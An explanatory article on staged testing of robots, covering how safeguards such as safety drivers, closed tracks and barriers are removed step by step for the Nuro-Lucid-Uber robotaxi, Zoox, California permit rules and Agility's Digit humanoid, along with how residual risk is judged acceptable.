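# Staged testing of robots: removing safeguards step by step and deciding how safe is safe enough

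## What staged testing is and the terms it uses

Staged testing brings a robot into use through a series of test periods, each with fewer protections than the last. A developer might start with a machine behind a fence, then take the fence away but keep the machine slow, then raise the speed while a person stands by with a stop button. The method suits any machine that can hurt people when it goes wrong, including factory arms, humanoid robots and surgical systems. Developers of self-driving vehicles have taken it furthest.

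One such vehicle is a robotaxi that three American companies are preparing for the San Francisco Bay Area. Nuro writes the driving software, Lucid builds the Gravity electric SUV, and Uber will own the fleet and take the bookings. They announced the project in July 2025.

### A robotaxi, stage by stage

Lucid delivered the first test cars to Nuro in September 2025. In late October people were still driving them by hand on public roads, according to Bloomberg's *Uber to Take on Waymo in San Francisco With Lucid Robotaxis* (2025). In November, Lucid (2025) published a plan to move next to closed-course testing, on a private track in Las Vegas with no public traffic, along with supervised driving in the Bay Area. Nuro also tests in simulation, where the software drives through a computer model of the road.

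In December 2025 the software began to drive on Bay Area streets, with a safety driver supervising each car. A safety driver is a trained person in a test vehicle who can take over the driving at once. Lucid (2026) calls this person an "autonomous vehicle operator", and other companies and reporters write "safety operator" or "safety monitor", but "safety driver" is the plainest name.

Uber employees began hailing the cars through the company's app in April 2026, with a safety driver still in the front seat, as Electrek's *Uber begins early test rides of Lucid Gravity robotaxis* (2026) reported. The software had already been driving on streets for four months, so the new element was the passenger. The Next Web's *Uber and Nuro begin employee testing of a Lucid Gravity robotaxi* names pickup and drop-off as a purpose of this stage and ranks them among the most demanding parts of the job.

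That spring Nuro also obtained a California permit to test the Gravity on public roads with nobody behind the wheel. *Lucid Gravity Robotaxis Get California Permit That Tesla Hasn't Even Applied For* (Kothari) dates the permit to April, while *Uber, Nuro and Lucid Pull the Safety Driver* (Faisal, 2026) dates it to May. Nuro first used the permit about half a year later, after running the cars with an empty driver's seat on the Las Vegas track, where staff tested encounters with pedestrians and with road users who violated the right of way.

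On November 24, 2026, the companies announced driverless tests on public roads in Palo Alto, Mountain View, Los Altos and Sunnyvale. Their cars in Houston kept their safety drivers, according to GeekRadar's *Uber’s Lucid robotaxi starts testing with the driver’s seat empty* (2026). The companies plan to offer the first driverless rides to Uber employees and then open them to the public in the first quarter of 2027. In January 2026, they had planned to carry customers before the end of that year. Paid public rides require further state permits.

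### Safeguards, domains and exposure

A safeguard is anything that limits the harm a robot can do if it acts wrongly. The safety driver, the private track and a cap on speed are all safeguards. A stage is a period of testing with a fixed set of safeguards and a stated condition for moving on.

Nuro tried doing without each of two safeguards separately before it first did without both in November. Its cars ran with nobody at the wheel on the Las Vegas track, where there was no public for them to hit, and they drove among the public on Bay Area streets with a person at the wheel.

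"Driverless" means operating with no person in the vehicle who is expected to take over. Passengers may be aboard, and people elsewhere may still be involved. Nuro's staff can take control of a vehicle remotely if necessary. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, says its remote staff can suggest or approve a different route but do not drive (Zoox, 2026). Removing the person expected to take over therefore removes a large safeguard but leaves others in place.

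The operating domain, which engineers call the "operational design domain", is the set of places, speeds, weather and other conditions in which a system may work. Nuro's driverless permit, for example, covers Santa Clara and San Mateo counties at up to 45 miles per hour, on wet or dry pavement, in light rain and in light to moderate fog. Electrek's *Nuro secures California driverless permit for Lucid Gravity Uber robotaxis* adds that the cars may run by day or night. Downpours and normal freeway speeds are outside the domain. The four cities where driverless testing began are all in Santa Clara County, so Nuro started in a smaller area than the state had allowed.

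A narrow domain is itself a safeguard, because a slower car hits less hard and a familiar street holds fewer surprises. But it also limits what a good safety record can prove. Waymo, the Alphabet company that runs the largest American robotaxi service, acknowledges in *Safe to Deploy* (2025) that every new geography brings new potential uncertainty and risk. Nuro's cars have empty seats in Palo Alto and occupied ones in Houston, which fits that view, although the two cities may just be at different points in the schedule.

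Exposure is how much a system operates, measured in miles, hours or tasks, and so how often it could cause harm. According to Future Transport-News, Nuro had nearly 100 test cars in spring 2026. At about the same time, Waymo had more than 3,000 robotaxis and was completing roughly 500,000 paid trips a week. A fault that occurs once in a million trips would appear about every two weeks at Waymo's volume, but might never appear in trips taken by a small group of Uber employees.

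### Why developers test in stages

Some faults appear only in the real setting, and the real setting has people in it. That is the whole reason for the method.

Simulation finds many problems before anyone is at risk. Zoox runs two kinds. In one, software searches invented traffic scenes for the conditions most likely to end in a collision, then generates variations on the worst of them. In the other, the latest driving software replays recordings from the company's fleet, favoring rare and dangerous moments. Scenes that depend on perception, meaning what the car can make out from its sensors, are hard to reproduce accurately in invented scenes and seldom occur in the recordings, so Zoox stages them on a closed course, where its engineers can repeat them safely.

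A closed course also leaves some situations untested, because it contains only what somebody thought to put there. Zoox therefore does its last check on public roads, with human drivers watching the vehicle, before it clears software for driverless use.

Regulators have settled on much the same mixture. In June 2026, a United Nations vehicle forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. Manufacturers are expected to prove their systems through simulation, track tests and real-world trials, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). They must also show that their simulators are credible, because otherwise the easiest way to pass would be to use a simulator that makes the system look safer than it is.

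Staged testing is a compromise between keeping a robot indoors until nobody can find another fault and releasing it everywhere at once. The developer exposes the robot to the street a little at a time, while something other than the robot's own competence limits the harm. Indoor testing alone would miss the faults that only a street produces. If the developer released the robot everywhere at once, it would learn about those faults when the robot injured people.

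This compromise still puts people at risk. Pedestrians and other drivers share the road with a test car whether or not they agreed to, and a safety driver can react too late. For an early stage, a developer can claim at most that the risk is small and that the information is worth having.

### Risk and what remains of it

Safety engineers define risk as the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity. Suppose a car's software misjudges a certain kind of junction once in every 10,000 miles, and the resulting crash does $20,000 of damage on average. The risk is then $2 per mile. A safety driver who catches 99 of every 100 such mistakes reduces it to 2 cents per mile. The expected harm of a 1,000-mile test is therefore $20 with the driver and $2,000 without.

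Total expected harm depends on the safeguards and the exposure, which a developer can control separately. A company that removes the safety driver can keep the total down for a while by running few cars over few miles, which is roughly what happens in an early driverless stage.

Multiplying severity by likelihood also gives a rare, severe harm the same score as one a thousand times milder and a thousand times more common, though hardly anyone would treat one death as interchangeable with a thousand dented bumpers. For its own decisions, Zoox estimates how many miles its robotaxis would travel per collision, per injury and per fatality, and sets a separate target for each. The company also acknowledges that severity and likelihood alone do not cover very rare emergencies, which barely affect an average. It tests those separately in simulation, where the robotaxi must do at least as well as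 an ordinary human driver.

Residual risk is the risk that remains after a developer has applied all its safeguards and fixes. It never reaches zero. Aurora, which develops self-driving trucks, points out in *Welcome to Safety Case 101* that some risk remains even when a company has met every objective and checked all its work two or three times. Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and Schnelle (2023), describing Waymo's approach, treat the judgment that a vehicle is safe as essentially a risk assessment. They tie residual risk to specific categories of hazard, which matters because a failed brake and an unseen pedestrian call for different evidence. Zoox also estimates risk separately for its driving software, its vehicle hardware and its operations, including mistakes by remote staff, and then adds the estimates together.

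An acceptance criterion is a condition that a system must meet for its residual risk to be judged acceptable. Zoox's main criterion is that the combined estimate must reach numerical targets, which the company derives from published crash data for human drivers and sets significantly higher. Waymo uses twelve criteria, some quantitative and some not, because it holds that no single measure is enough. Nuro describes its condition more loosely. Its vehicles pass through dozens of categories of validation before driverless approval, and it bases the decision to launch on goals from its commercial, safety, legal and policy staff.

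A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a given system is acceptably safe for a given use. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account of the draft UN rules, breaks it into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim might be that the car stops for pedestrians after dark anywhere in its operating domain. The evidence might be a set of track results and a count of night miles, and the argument would be the reasons why those results are enough to support the claim. The use matters because an argument that is sound for a Gravity with a safety driver may fail for the same car without one.

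### Two problems that staging creates

A developer has to use evidence gathered with a safeguard in place to support a claim about operating without it. By November 2026 Nuro had nearly a year of supervised driving on record, but some of the good outcomes may have been due to the people supervising the software. In the junction example, a supervised fleet would crash once in a million miles, and the software alone would crash a hundred times as often. A developer could not learn this from the supervised fleet's crash record alone.

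Safety drivers also do small jobs that are easy to overlook. For example, GeekRadar notes that when a car stops for a pedestrian the passenger cannot see, the safety driver can explain the delay, but in a driverless car a screen has to do it. The vehicle may also change when the driver is removed. Zoox makes its final supervised check in retrofitted test vehicles, while its driverless service uses a robotaxi that it designed from scratch. Its engineers must therefore apply their conclusions from the test vehicles to a different vehicle that also has no safety driver.

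Testing can estimate how many miles a car will travel between injuries, but it can't determine how much remaining risk is acceptable. Somebody must judge what risk people may fairly impose on one another, and at present the companies make much of that judgment themselves. Zoox chose for itself how much safer than human drivers its cars should be. Waymo wrote in 2025 that the industry had no consensus on how to build the case for readiness. The UN rules require the absence of unreasonable risk and driving at least as good as a competent human's, but the draft that Sidley describes set no numerical standard of performance. Under that draft, manufacturers would argue where unreasonable risk begins, and national authorities would decide.

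## Choosing the stages and the order in which safeguards are removed

A test car on a public street usually has several safeguards, and its developer has to decide which to remove first. The choice is difficult because the effect of removing one safeguard can depend on which others remain. For example, a low speed gives the safety driver more time to react, and an alert safety driver makes a higher speed less dangerous.

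### The model from flight testing

Aircraft testers faced this problem long before driverless cars existed. An aircraft's "flight envelope" is the range of speeds, altitudes and maneuvers it can fly without breaking up or going out of control. Engineers predict the envelope from calculations and wind-tunnel tests, but they don't know the true limits of a new design until somebody flies it. The test pilot therefore begins well inside the predicted limits, often leaving the landing gear down for the whole first flight. The team then works outward a little at a time, which testers call envelope expansion.

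One example is flutter, a vibration of the wing or tail that draws energy from the airflow and can destroy an aircraft in seconds. At each new speed, the crew shakes the structure and engineers measure the damping, or how quickly the vibration dies away. If the damping falls from 6 percent at 300 knots to 5 percent at 330 and 4 percent at 360, a straight line through those points reaches zero at 480 knots. The team might therefore clear the aircraft for 390 knots, where the line predicts 3 percent. If they measured 2 percent there, they would stop and find out why.

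Vehicle testing also proceeds in small steps, each with a condition for taking the next, and the chase car does the job of the chase plane. But the safety driver can't be removed gradually. In flight testing, airspeed can rise by 30 knots at a time, and the damping gives some warning of what lies ahead. No instrument reading falls gradually toward zero as the driver's removal approaches. Developers can still change the area, speed, hours and number of cars in small steps, so they tend to adjust those when the driver gets out.

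### What each safeguard catches

Few developers use every safeguard in this table at once, and the replacements are seldom complete.

| Safeguard | Failure it catches | What has to replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Closed course | Any driving error that would reach the public | Track and simulation results, then a safety driver |
| Safety driver | Missed objects, bad decisions, sudden system faults | Software that notices its own faults and stops safely, with remote staff for slower problems |
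| Second observer | Lapses by the safety driver, events that nobody records | Cameras on the driver, automatic logging |
| Chase car | Traffic closing in from behind, a stranded test car | Hazard lights, a recovery crew |
| Remote stop | A car that keeps going when it should not | Onboard fault detection that works without a data link |
| Speed and weather limits | Late detection, long braking distances, blinded sensors | Tests in the new conditions, software that recognizes when it has left its domain |
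| Small fleet | Faults that every car shares | Fleet-wide monitoring, a quick way to withdraw software |
| No passengers | Injuries to riders, mistakes with doors and drop-offs | Belt and door checks, a voice link to staff |
| Manual controls | Anything a person could fix by driving the car | Remote driving or a tow truck |

The safety driver covers the widest range of problems. In its *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026), which explains its permit rules for self-driving vehicles, the California Department of Motor Vehicles expects a safety driver to watch the surroundings, the vehicle's steering and braking, and the behavior of the driving system.

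Remote staff can't match that, because their video arrives late and the link may fail. At 45 miles per hour a car travels 66 feet per second, so with a half-second delay it travels 33 feet before the person watching sees what happened. In the *Initial Statement of Reasons* that accompanied its April 2025 draft rules, the California DMV called for a redundant communications network and an account of what the car can do if the connection degrades. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority, a local planning agency, asked for an enforceable limit on the delay, but the DMV decided that manufacturers need only describe their average and maximum delays and how they tested the system.

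A remote driver can steer the car from elsewhere, while a remote assistant only gives it guidance. The DMV called the remote driver "akin to a test driver". San Francisco, in comments published by its transport agency, SFMTA, supported individual permits for both jobs but questioned whether the proposed standards were adequate. The final rules require permits for remote drivers but not for remote assistants.

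Part of a second observer's job is to make sure the first one pays attention, although the second observer looks like the easiest safeguard to remove. Uber cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one in late 2017. In March 2018, one of those cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, while the lone safety driver was looking at a phone. A second person in the car might not have prevented the crash.

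Keeping the fleet small protects against failures that can't appear when testing a single car. When a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco in December 2025, so many Waymo cars asked remote staff for confirmation at the same time that replies came late and some cars blocked the streets. With only ten cars, the staff could probably have replied in time.

### One removal at a time, or several

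The usual argument for removing one safeguard at a time is that the developer then knows what caused any change in the results. A second argument is based on how the effects of safeguards multiply.

Suppose a car's software fails to brake for one in every 100 pedestrians who step into the road. A safety driver prevents 19 of every 20 resulting collisions, and a low speed limit prevents nine of every 10 of those that remain. If the two safeguards work independently, the car hits one pedestrian in 20,000 such encounters. The rate is one in 2,000 without the speed limit, one in 1,000 without the driver, and one in 100 without either. A developer who lifted the speed limit first would still see few collisions, and might then remove the driver, which would make collisions 20 times as frequent.

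Removing safeguards one at a time takes longer, however, and each intermediate stage also exposes the public to a test vehicle. Some safeguards can't be removed separately. When Zoox moves from its retrofitted test cars to its robotaxi, which has no steering wheel, it removes the safety driver and the manual controls together.

The same arithmetic supports narrowing the operating domain when the human leaves. In the example, a car that loses its driver but keeps its speed limit is ten times safer than one that loses both. Limiting speed is especially useful because braking distance grows with the square of speed. A car needs more than three times the distance to brake from 45 miles per hour as from 25. Nuro narrowed the domain in this way when it started driverless tests in a smaller area than its permit covered. The drawback is that the company then collects its driverless record on easier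 streets and has to repeat much of the work elsewhere.

California applied the idea to freight in new rules that allow autonomous trucks but, for now, bar them from carrying bulk liquids, oversize loads and hazardous materials that need a warning placard. The trucks also can't use roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less, except on a direct route between places such as depots and fueling stations. Gatik, which develops self-driving trucks, objected that the road restriction had no basis in safety. The California DMV kept it because of the complexity of residential streets, school zones and city centers. These low-speed roads are harder to drive on, so ordering the stages by speed alone would have opened the harder roads first.

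Most developers let employees ride before the public. Employees understand the risks and can describe faults in terms engineers can use. But they are poor stand-ins for customers because they are less likely to fall asleep, bring small children or leave a door open. They may also find it hard to refuse a ride their employer wants them to take. Using employees as passengers doesn't reduce the risk to people outside the car. California's truck rules include a similar stage, in which a freight truck may carry the manufacturer's staff, business partners and outside validators for testing and demonstrations, but not members of the public.

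### Steps that are hard to take back

Steps that are hard to reverse are best left until last, because when a test goes badly, the quickest remedy is to restore the safeguard just removed. A developer can restore a speed limit with a software setting. A safety driver can return to an ordinary car the next morning, but not to one without a steering wheel.

On July 30, 2026, US federal regulators cleared Zoox to charge for rides in its robotaxi, which has no steering wheel, once the company has state and local approval. ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026) reported that Zoox had been giving free rides in Las Vegas and San Francisco since 2025. In June, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle-safety regulator, had also proposed allowing robotaxis without brake pedals, but the proposal was still pending at the end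 of July. NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, argued that the old standards assumed a human driver because their writers could not have foreseen a car that drove itself.

Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, did not dispute that history, but it objected that Zoox had not supplied detailed evidence that its vehicles could operate safely on public roads. "Yet there really was no data behind the promises," said Peter Kurdock, the group's general counsel. That objection matters more when a step is hard to reverse, because a regulator who approves it on thin evidence has fewer ways to correct the mistake.

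Removing a vehicle's manual controls leaves fewer options when something goes wrong, as Zoox's comments on California's rules show. The company accepted that the state might impose restrictions gradually, but asked that any order to put a human driver back apply only to vehicles that a human can drive. It also opposed requiring an override that would let police and firefighters move a car, warning that this could ground its fleet. The California DMV agreed to require access to an override only in vehicles that have one. Without manual controls, a stopped robotaxi can be moved only by its own software, a remote driver or a tow truck.

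In one sense Zoox took the irreversible step first, because it designed its robotaxi without manual controls from the start. But it developed the software in cars that still have steering wheels, so if the software gets worse, it can park the robotaxis and send those cars out again with safety drivers. This is reasonable while the robotaxi fleet is small, but parking every vehicle becomes expensive as the fleet grows, and Amazon hopes eventually to build as many as 10,000 a year.

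### California's three permits

California's current rules, finalized on April 28, 2026, set the main order of the stages by law. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a manufacturer must first test with a safety driver, then test driverless, and then apply for commercial deployment, with a separate permit for each step. Each of the two testing phases requires 50,000 miles for cars and 500,000 for heavy trucks, so the minimum before a deployment permit is 100,000 miles for cars and one million for heavy trucks.

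Companies add up the miles across their fleets. A hundred test cars, about as many as Nuro had in spring 2026, would reach a total of 50,000 miles in a week or two, after driving 500 miles each. The miles must cover the whole operating domain, so a company can't collect them all on one quiet road.

The next table shows the supervised miles a manufacturer needs before it can apply for a driverless testing permit or a major change to one. The details come from the 2025 draft, and the department kept the draft's mileage requirements in the final rules.

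| Vehicle | First driverless permit | Major change to that permit | The DMV's reason for the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars and other light vehicles | 50,000 miles, all in California | 25,000 | Test records of companies that had already obtained driverless permits |
| Low-speed vehicles | 10,000 | 10,000 | More limited routes |
| Heavy trucks | 500,000, at least 100,000 of them in California | 250,000, at least 50,000 of them in California | Truck fleets' mileage in other states, longer routes and higher speeds |

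Major changes include a new area, a new type of road, different hours, a different vehicle model or a rise in top speed of more than 15 miles per hour. The California DMV set lower minimums for changes because the company has already been through a full application. But the company must bring back a safety driver for the new miles, much as a flight-test team slows down again when it attaches a new load to the wing. The draft would have let trucking companies drive those miles under their existing driverless permits, and the DMV corrected that as an error.

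Routine software updates don't count as major changes. Wayve, a British developer whose software learns continually, had argued that updating the permit for each one would be impractical, and the department agreed. This is a little odd, because new software can change a car's behavior on every street at once, while a new neighborhood changes only one part of the test. California lets developers decide how much supervised driving a routine update needs.

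A driverless application must also describe the company's safety case, including functional safety (what happens when a component fails), the safety of the intended function (what happens when everything works but the design is inadequate), AI safety, cybersecurity and operations. California DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Second Modified Regulatory Text* explains that the department prescribes no single standard because no overarching one exists. The department asks for an explanation of how the evidence supports the case, but does not require all of the evidence, which may be highly technical and voluminous.

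Waymo objected to calling the requirement a safety case, arguing that a true safety case consists of detailed claims and proprietary evidence, while the state was asking for summaries. Teamsters California, the union, complained that the requirement was vague and easy to manipulate, and wanted companies to conform to UL 4600, a published standard for the safety of autonomous products. Despite their opposing perspectives, both had noticed that a regulator reading a description must take a good deal on trust. The California DMV can ask for more information and consult outside experts, but it is not required to do either.

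### Where the mileages came from, and who objected

The California DMV based the 50,000-mile minimum on test data from companies to which it had already granted driverless permits. The minimum can keep out a company with almost no experience, but it doesn't show that the earlier permit decisions were right, and 50,000 miles is far too little driving to measure a rate of serious crashes.

The California DMV requires light vehicles to drive all their qualifying miles in California because, it reasoned, they will work in places as complicated as San Francisco. Trucks may drive most of theirs in other states if the roads, speeds, climate, signs and markings are similar. The Consumer Attorneys of California opposed any credit for out-of-state driving. The DMV answered that its in-state minimum protected against surprises from local conditions, such as the freeways of Los Angeles and the Bay Area.

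Commenters disagreed about whether the minimums were too low or too high. Knight-Swift, a large trucking company, thought 500,000 miles too few to compare an autonomous truck with a human-driven one. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority wanted a million. Kodiak, which develops autonomous trucks, called the minimums arbitrary and potentially wasteful and preferred a case-by-case evaluation. Stack, another truck developer, also thought they were arbitrary, and unfair to heavy vehicles.

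The California DMV replied to the request for a million miles that such a requirement might burden manufacturers disproportionately, particularly those with low-speed or limited-domain vehicles, without a matching gain in safety. This is not a strong answer, since the state could have left the separate minimum for low-speed vehicles unchanged. The department gave Kodiak a better answer, writing that mileage is one indicator among several and that it will also examine the safety case, crashes, hard braking, system failures and cars that get stuck. On this view, the mileage requirement mainly ensures that the department has enough data to examine.

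Waabi, a truck developer that relies heavily on simulation, asked the state to count validated virtual miles. The department defended on-road testing in its reply and did not mention simulation. Simulation can't replace road testing, but it can repeat a rare emergency thousands of times, while a truck may never encounter that emergency in half a million miles of ordinary freeway driving. Companies get no credit for that work under a rule that counts only road miles.

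Companies with vehicles that cannot be driven manually had a more basic problem, because the first permit requires a safety driver. The Coalition for Safe Autonomous Vehicles and Electrification, an industry group, asked for an alternative route. The California DMV refused because test miles count toward the driving system's record, not the vehicle's, so a manufacturer may earn them in any suitable car. This helps a company like Zoox, but the manufacturer still has to show by other means that the record carries over to the new vehicle.

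The San Francisco authority's most practical objection was that permit fees would pay for too little staff time. A testing permit costs $3,600, which covers less than two days of work at $250 an hour. Fees from 30 manufacturers would bring in about $100,000 a year, less than the cost of one full-time employee. The department replied that it had to balance recovering its costs against keeping the market open to new companies. If mileage is only the entry requirement and the real judgment lies in reading the safety case, the state has defined the mileage requirement precisely but underfunded the more expensive review.

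### Smaller steps in Chinese cities

In California a safety driver must sit in the driver's seat. A company that moved this person to the passenger seat would need a driverless permit, just as it would if it removed them from the car. Beijing has allowed smaller steps. In April 2022 it let Baidu and Pony.ai, two Chinese robotaxi developers, carry the public with the driver's seat empty and a safety operator in the front passenger seat. Later that year it let them test with the operator in the back, and in March 2023 it permitted rides with no staff aboard in part of Yizhuang, a suburban development zone.

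Each move leaves the operator less able to help. An operator in the passenger seat can usually stop the car but can't steer it, so this stage helps test whether the software still depends on human steering. Tesla put operators in this seat when it opened its Austin service in June 2025. But stopping is the wrong response to some failures, such as those on a railroad crossing or in fast traffic, so a passenger-seat operator may offer little more protection there than no operator at all. An operator in the back seat is further from the road and the controls, and can mostly just reassure passengers and report what happened.

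Other Chinese cities skipped some of these steps and limited exposure instead. In August 2022 Wuhan and Chongqing let Baidu charge for rides with no staff in the car, but only with five cars in each city, during the day and in designated districts. California's rules set no comparable starting limit on the number of cars. The San Francisco authority had asked for permits that would cap fleet size at first and let the fleet grow as the company demonstrated its performance. Instead, manufacturers propose the areas, road types, hours and weather in which their cars will operate, subject to approval by the California DMV, which can later order a smaller fleet if safety requires it.

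## Stages for robots that work beside people

Most safeguards on a test car work by stopping it. The car may stop in a bad place, but it stays upright. A two-legged robot can fall when it stops, and it may land on the person the stop was meant to protect. It also can't stay safe by keeping away from everything, because its job is to pick things up and carry them. Developers therefore spend the early stages building safeguards into the robot so that they can later remove the barrier around it.

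### Digit behind its barriers

Digit is a two-legged robot that moves bins and baskets in warehouses and factories. *Built for the Real World*, by its maker Agility Robotics, describes the safeguards in each generation of the robot. The third generation still had only a remote emergency stop. The engineers then added a safety controller, a separate device that can intervene when the main software goes wrong. They put it outside the robot, which created a new hazard because Digit fell over if it lost communication with the controller.

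The next version of Digit carried its safety controller on board, so the controller could step in even if the main control system had a bug or made a bad decision. Agility also added a controlled stop, which lets the robot come to rest before its power goes off, and a hand-held pendant that lets the customer's staff intervene. The company decided that these measures were still not enough to protect people nearby, so every Digit it has deployed works inside a "workcell", an area enclosed by physical barriers. At a factory owned by Schaeffler, a German parts maker, Digit works behind plexiglass, carrying 25-pound baskets from a press to a conveyor, and cannot detect people.

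The barriers take up a lot of floor space. Daniel Diez, Agility's chief business officer, argued that a customer can't put 150 robots in a warehouse if each one needs a 10-by-20 plexiglass enclosure, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). If Diez meant feet, the enclosures would cover 30,000 square feet.

With Digit 5, unveiled in September 2026, Agility is trying to do without them. The robot has sensors and software to detect people, can stop or sit down when someone comes close, and uses lights and sounds to warn people before it moves. *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (Koetsier, 2026) adds that a partner, FORT Robotics, is supplying a stop pendant and a way to extend the robot's awareness beyond its own sensors. Agility still keeps the safety decisions on board, so a lost connection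 should no longer bring the robot down.

Nobody has yet shown that this works in a customer's building. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026) calls work without barriers in November 2026 a development objective. Agility expects to give early customers access in the first half of 2027 and to sell Digit 5 generally by the end of that year. GXO, a logistics company, plans to open two more sites with Digit 4 and switch to Digit 5 later.

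### Why cutting the power is a poor safeguard

Pressing the emergency stop on an ordinary factory arm cuts the power, and brakes lock the joints in place. Engineers call this a category 0 stop. On a walking robot, the same button can cause a fall more dangerous than the original problem, according to Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision*.

A category 1 stop keeps the power on until the machine has come to rest, then cuts it. Digit's motors stay powered until the robot can stop gently, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*. A two-legged robot also has to come to rest in a position it can hold without power, which is a good reason for Digit 5 to sit.

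Digit 5 weighs 129 kilograms (284 pounds), so a fall from standing releases a lot of energy. If its center of mass drops 0.9 meters, the fall releases about 1,140 joules (mass times gravity times height, or 129 × 9.8 × 0.9). A 25-pound weight would have to fall about 33 feet to release as much.

The controlled stop needs working motors, balance sensors and software, so if a knee motor fails in mid-step, pressing the pendant won't keep the robot upright. A sturdy barrier still protects people in that case because it has no moving parts and doesn't depend on the robot. It therefore makes sense to remove the barrier last.

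A study group at the IEEE, a professional body for engineers, reached a similar view. In *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*, Prather and Keller (2025) call stability the most significant technical and safety barrier to deployment. The average humanoid in their survey weighs 66 kilograms and could trap a toddler or an elderly person if it slumped to the ground. Digit 5 weighs almost twice as much.

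### Limits on contact and distance

The main safety standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, from the International Organization for Standardization. Its 2025 edition incorporates ISO/TS 15066, an earlier specification on how people and robots may share a space. IBF Solutions, a machinery-safety firm, lists three ways of doing so: a person guides the robot by hand, the robot keeps its distance from the person ("speed and separation monitoring"), or the robot may touch the person but only below set limits ("power and force limiting").

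The contact limits depend on the part of the body and on whether the person can move away. A person can move back if a robot arm bumps their shoulder, but not if it clamps their hand against a workbench. SICK's *More safety for humans and machines* describes the limits as the permissible force and pressure in a collision. Pressure needs its own limit because a narrow edge can injure someone with a force that would be harmless from a padded surface. The table gives some of the limits from the 2016 specification, which set them near the point where contact begins to hurt.

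| Body region | Clamped: maximum force | Clamped: maximum pressure | Free impact: maximum force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 newtons (15 pounds) | 110 newtons per square centimeter | No contact allowed |
| Chest | 140 newtons (31 pounds) | 120 to 170 | 280 newtons |
| Abdomen | 110 newtons (25 pounds) | 140 | 220 newtons |
| Hands and fingers | 140 newtons (31 pounds) | 190 to 300 | 280 newtons |
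| Thighs and knees | 220 newtons (49 pounds) | 220 to 250 | 440 newtons |

An integrator, the company that installs the robot, can press or strike a measuring device with the arm and compare the readings with the limits. The limits suit an arm bolted to the floor but don't help much with a robot that can fall. Under the 2016 specification, a free impact may transfer no more than about 1.6 joules to the chest, and a falling Digit 5 would carry about 700 times as much. Only part of that energy would go into a person underneath, but the difference is too large for padding or gentle arm control to make up.

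Speed and separation monitoring requires the robot to stop before a person can reach it. Suppose a person walks toward a fixed arm at 5.2 feet per second, and the arm needs 0.1 seconds to detect them and 0.4 seconds to stop. The person covers 2.6 feet in that time. If the arm is moving toward them at 3 feet per second, it covers 0.3 feet before braking and 0.6 feet while braking. With a foot added for sensor error, the arm has to start reacting when the person is 4.5 feet away.

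For a walking robot that moves at the same speed but needs 1.5 seconds to steady itself and stop, the distance grows to about 12 feet. If the robot might also topple toward the person, the developer has to add its height, roughly another 6 feet. The total of 18 feet is nearly the length of the enclosure that Diez wants to remove. Unlike the enclosure, this space would move with the robot, which could keep working whenever nobody was inside it. But in a crowded aisle, the robot would spend much of its shift standing still or sitting.

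### What Agility has to show before the barriers go

Agility's immediate goal is "cooperative" safety, in which people and robots share a space but don't handle the same object. Handling the same object at the same time would need "collaborative" safety. Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion* (2025) reported that Melonee Wise, then Agility's chief product officer, drew this distinction and said that no humanoid was yet cooperatively safe. Wise named seven problems to solve first, including detecting people reliably, keeping control of the load and building hands that are safe to be near.

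Detection is probably the hardest to prove. A barrier holds back even people no sensor has noticed, but a detector has to find the worker crouching behind a pallet or reaching in from the side, and it can miss them even when every component works. Agility says developers should measure how well detection AI performs, identify why it fails and keep monitoring it after deployment, but it has not said how many misses it would accept.

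The stopping tests have to cover more than an empty-handed robot on a level floor. Digit 5 can carry 50 pounds, and a load shifts the robot's balance and can injure someone if it drops. The developer would need to show that the robot can stop or sit safely with a full load, on a worn floor and partway through a turn. It would also need to show that people stay clear of the area where the robot could fall if the stop fails.

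Agility reports more than 65,000 hours of operation across its customer programs. Those hours are good evidence of how often Digit breaks down or loses its balance, but almost no evidence of how it behaves with a person two steps away. The Digit at Schaeffler's factory weighs 143 pounds, half as much as the new Digit 5, which has redesigned legs and carries a heavier load. Agility could test the new body separately from the removal of the barriers by first running Digit 5 behind the old barriers, with detection switched on, and counting the people it fails to detect.

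### The missing standard for balancing robots

ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of robots that move around. In its case for a new standard, the British standards body BSI notes that the rules for driverless industrial trucks exclude balancing machines and that ISO 13482, the standard for service robots, does not cover industry. None of the three standards therefore fully covers a humanoid in a warehouse.

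ISO 25785-1 should fill that gap. It covers industrial robots with "actively controlled stability", which need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. By mid-2026 it was at the committee draft stage, with committee members reviewing the text, according to ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*. A wider enquiry and a final approval stage normally follow. Novanta, a component maker that takes part in the work, says in *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* that development began in July 2025 and has a three-year timeline. On that schedule, ISO would publish the standard in mid-2028, some months after Agility plans to put Digit 5 on general sale.

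The first customers to work without barriers would then have to rely largely on Agility's own safety argument. Agility also helps to write the standard, and its employee Kevin Reese leads the project. It makes sense to include the companies that build balancing robots, because they best understand how those robots fail, but they also benefit if the standard describes something they can already do.

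China plans mandatory national standards for humanoid robots, including standards for electrical and mechanical safety, whereas ISO standards are voluntary. Its industry ministry announced the plans on December 2, 2026, according to *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (周 and 张, 2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua. The proposals to begin drafting the standards are open for comment for one week. An ethics standard in the same package would require robots to ask for the user's confirmation before intimate physical contact.

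### Home robots and their remote operators

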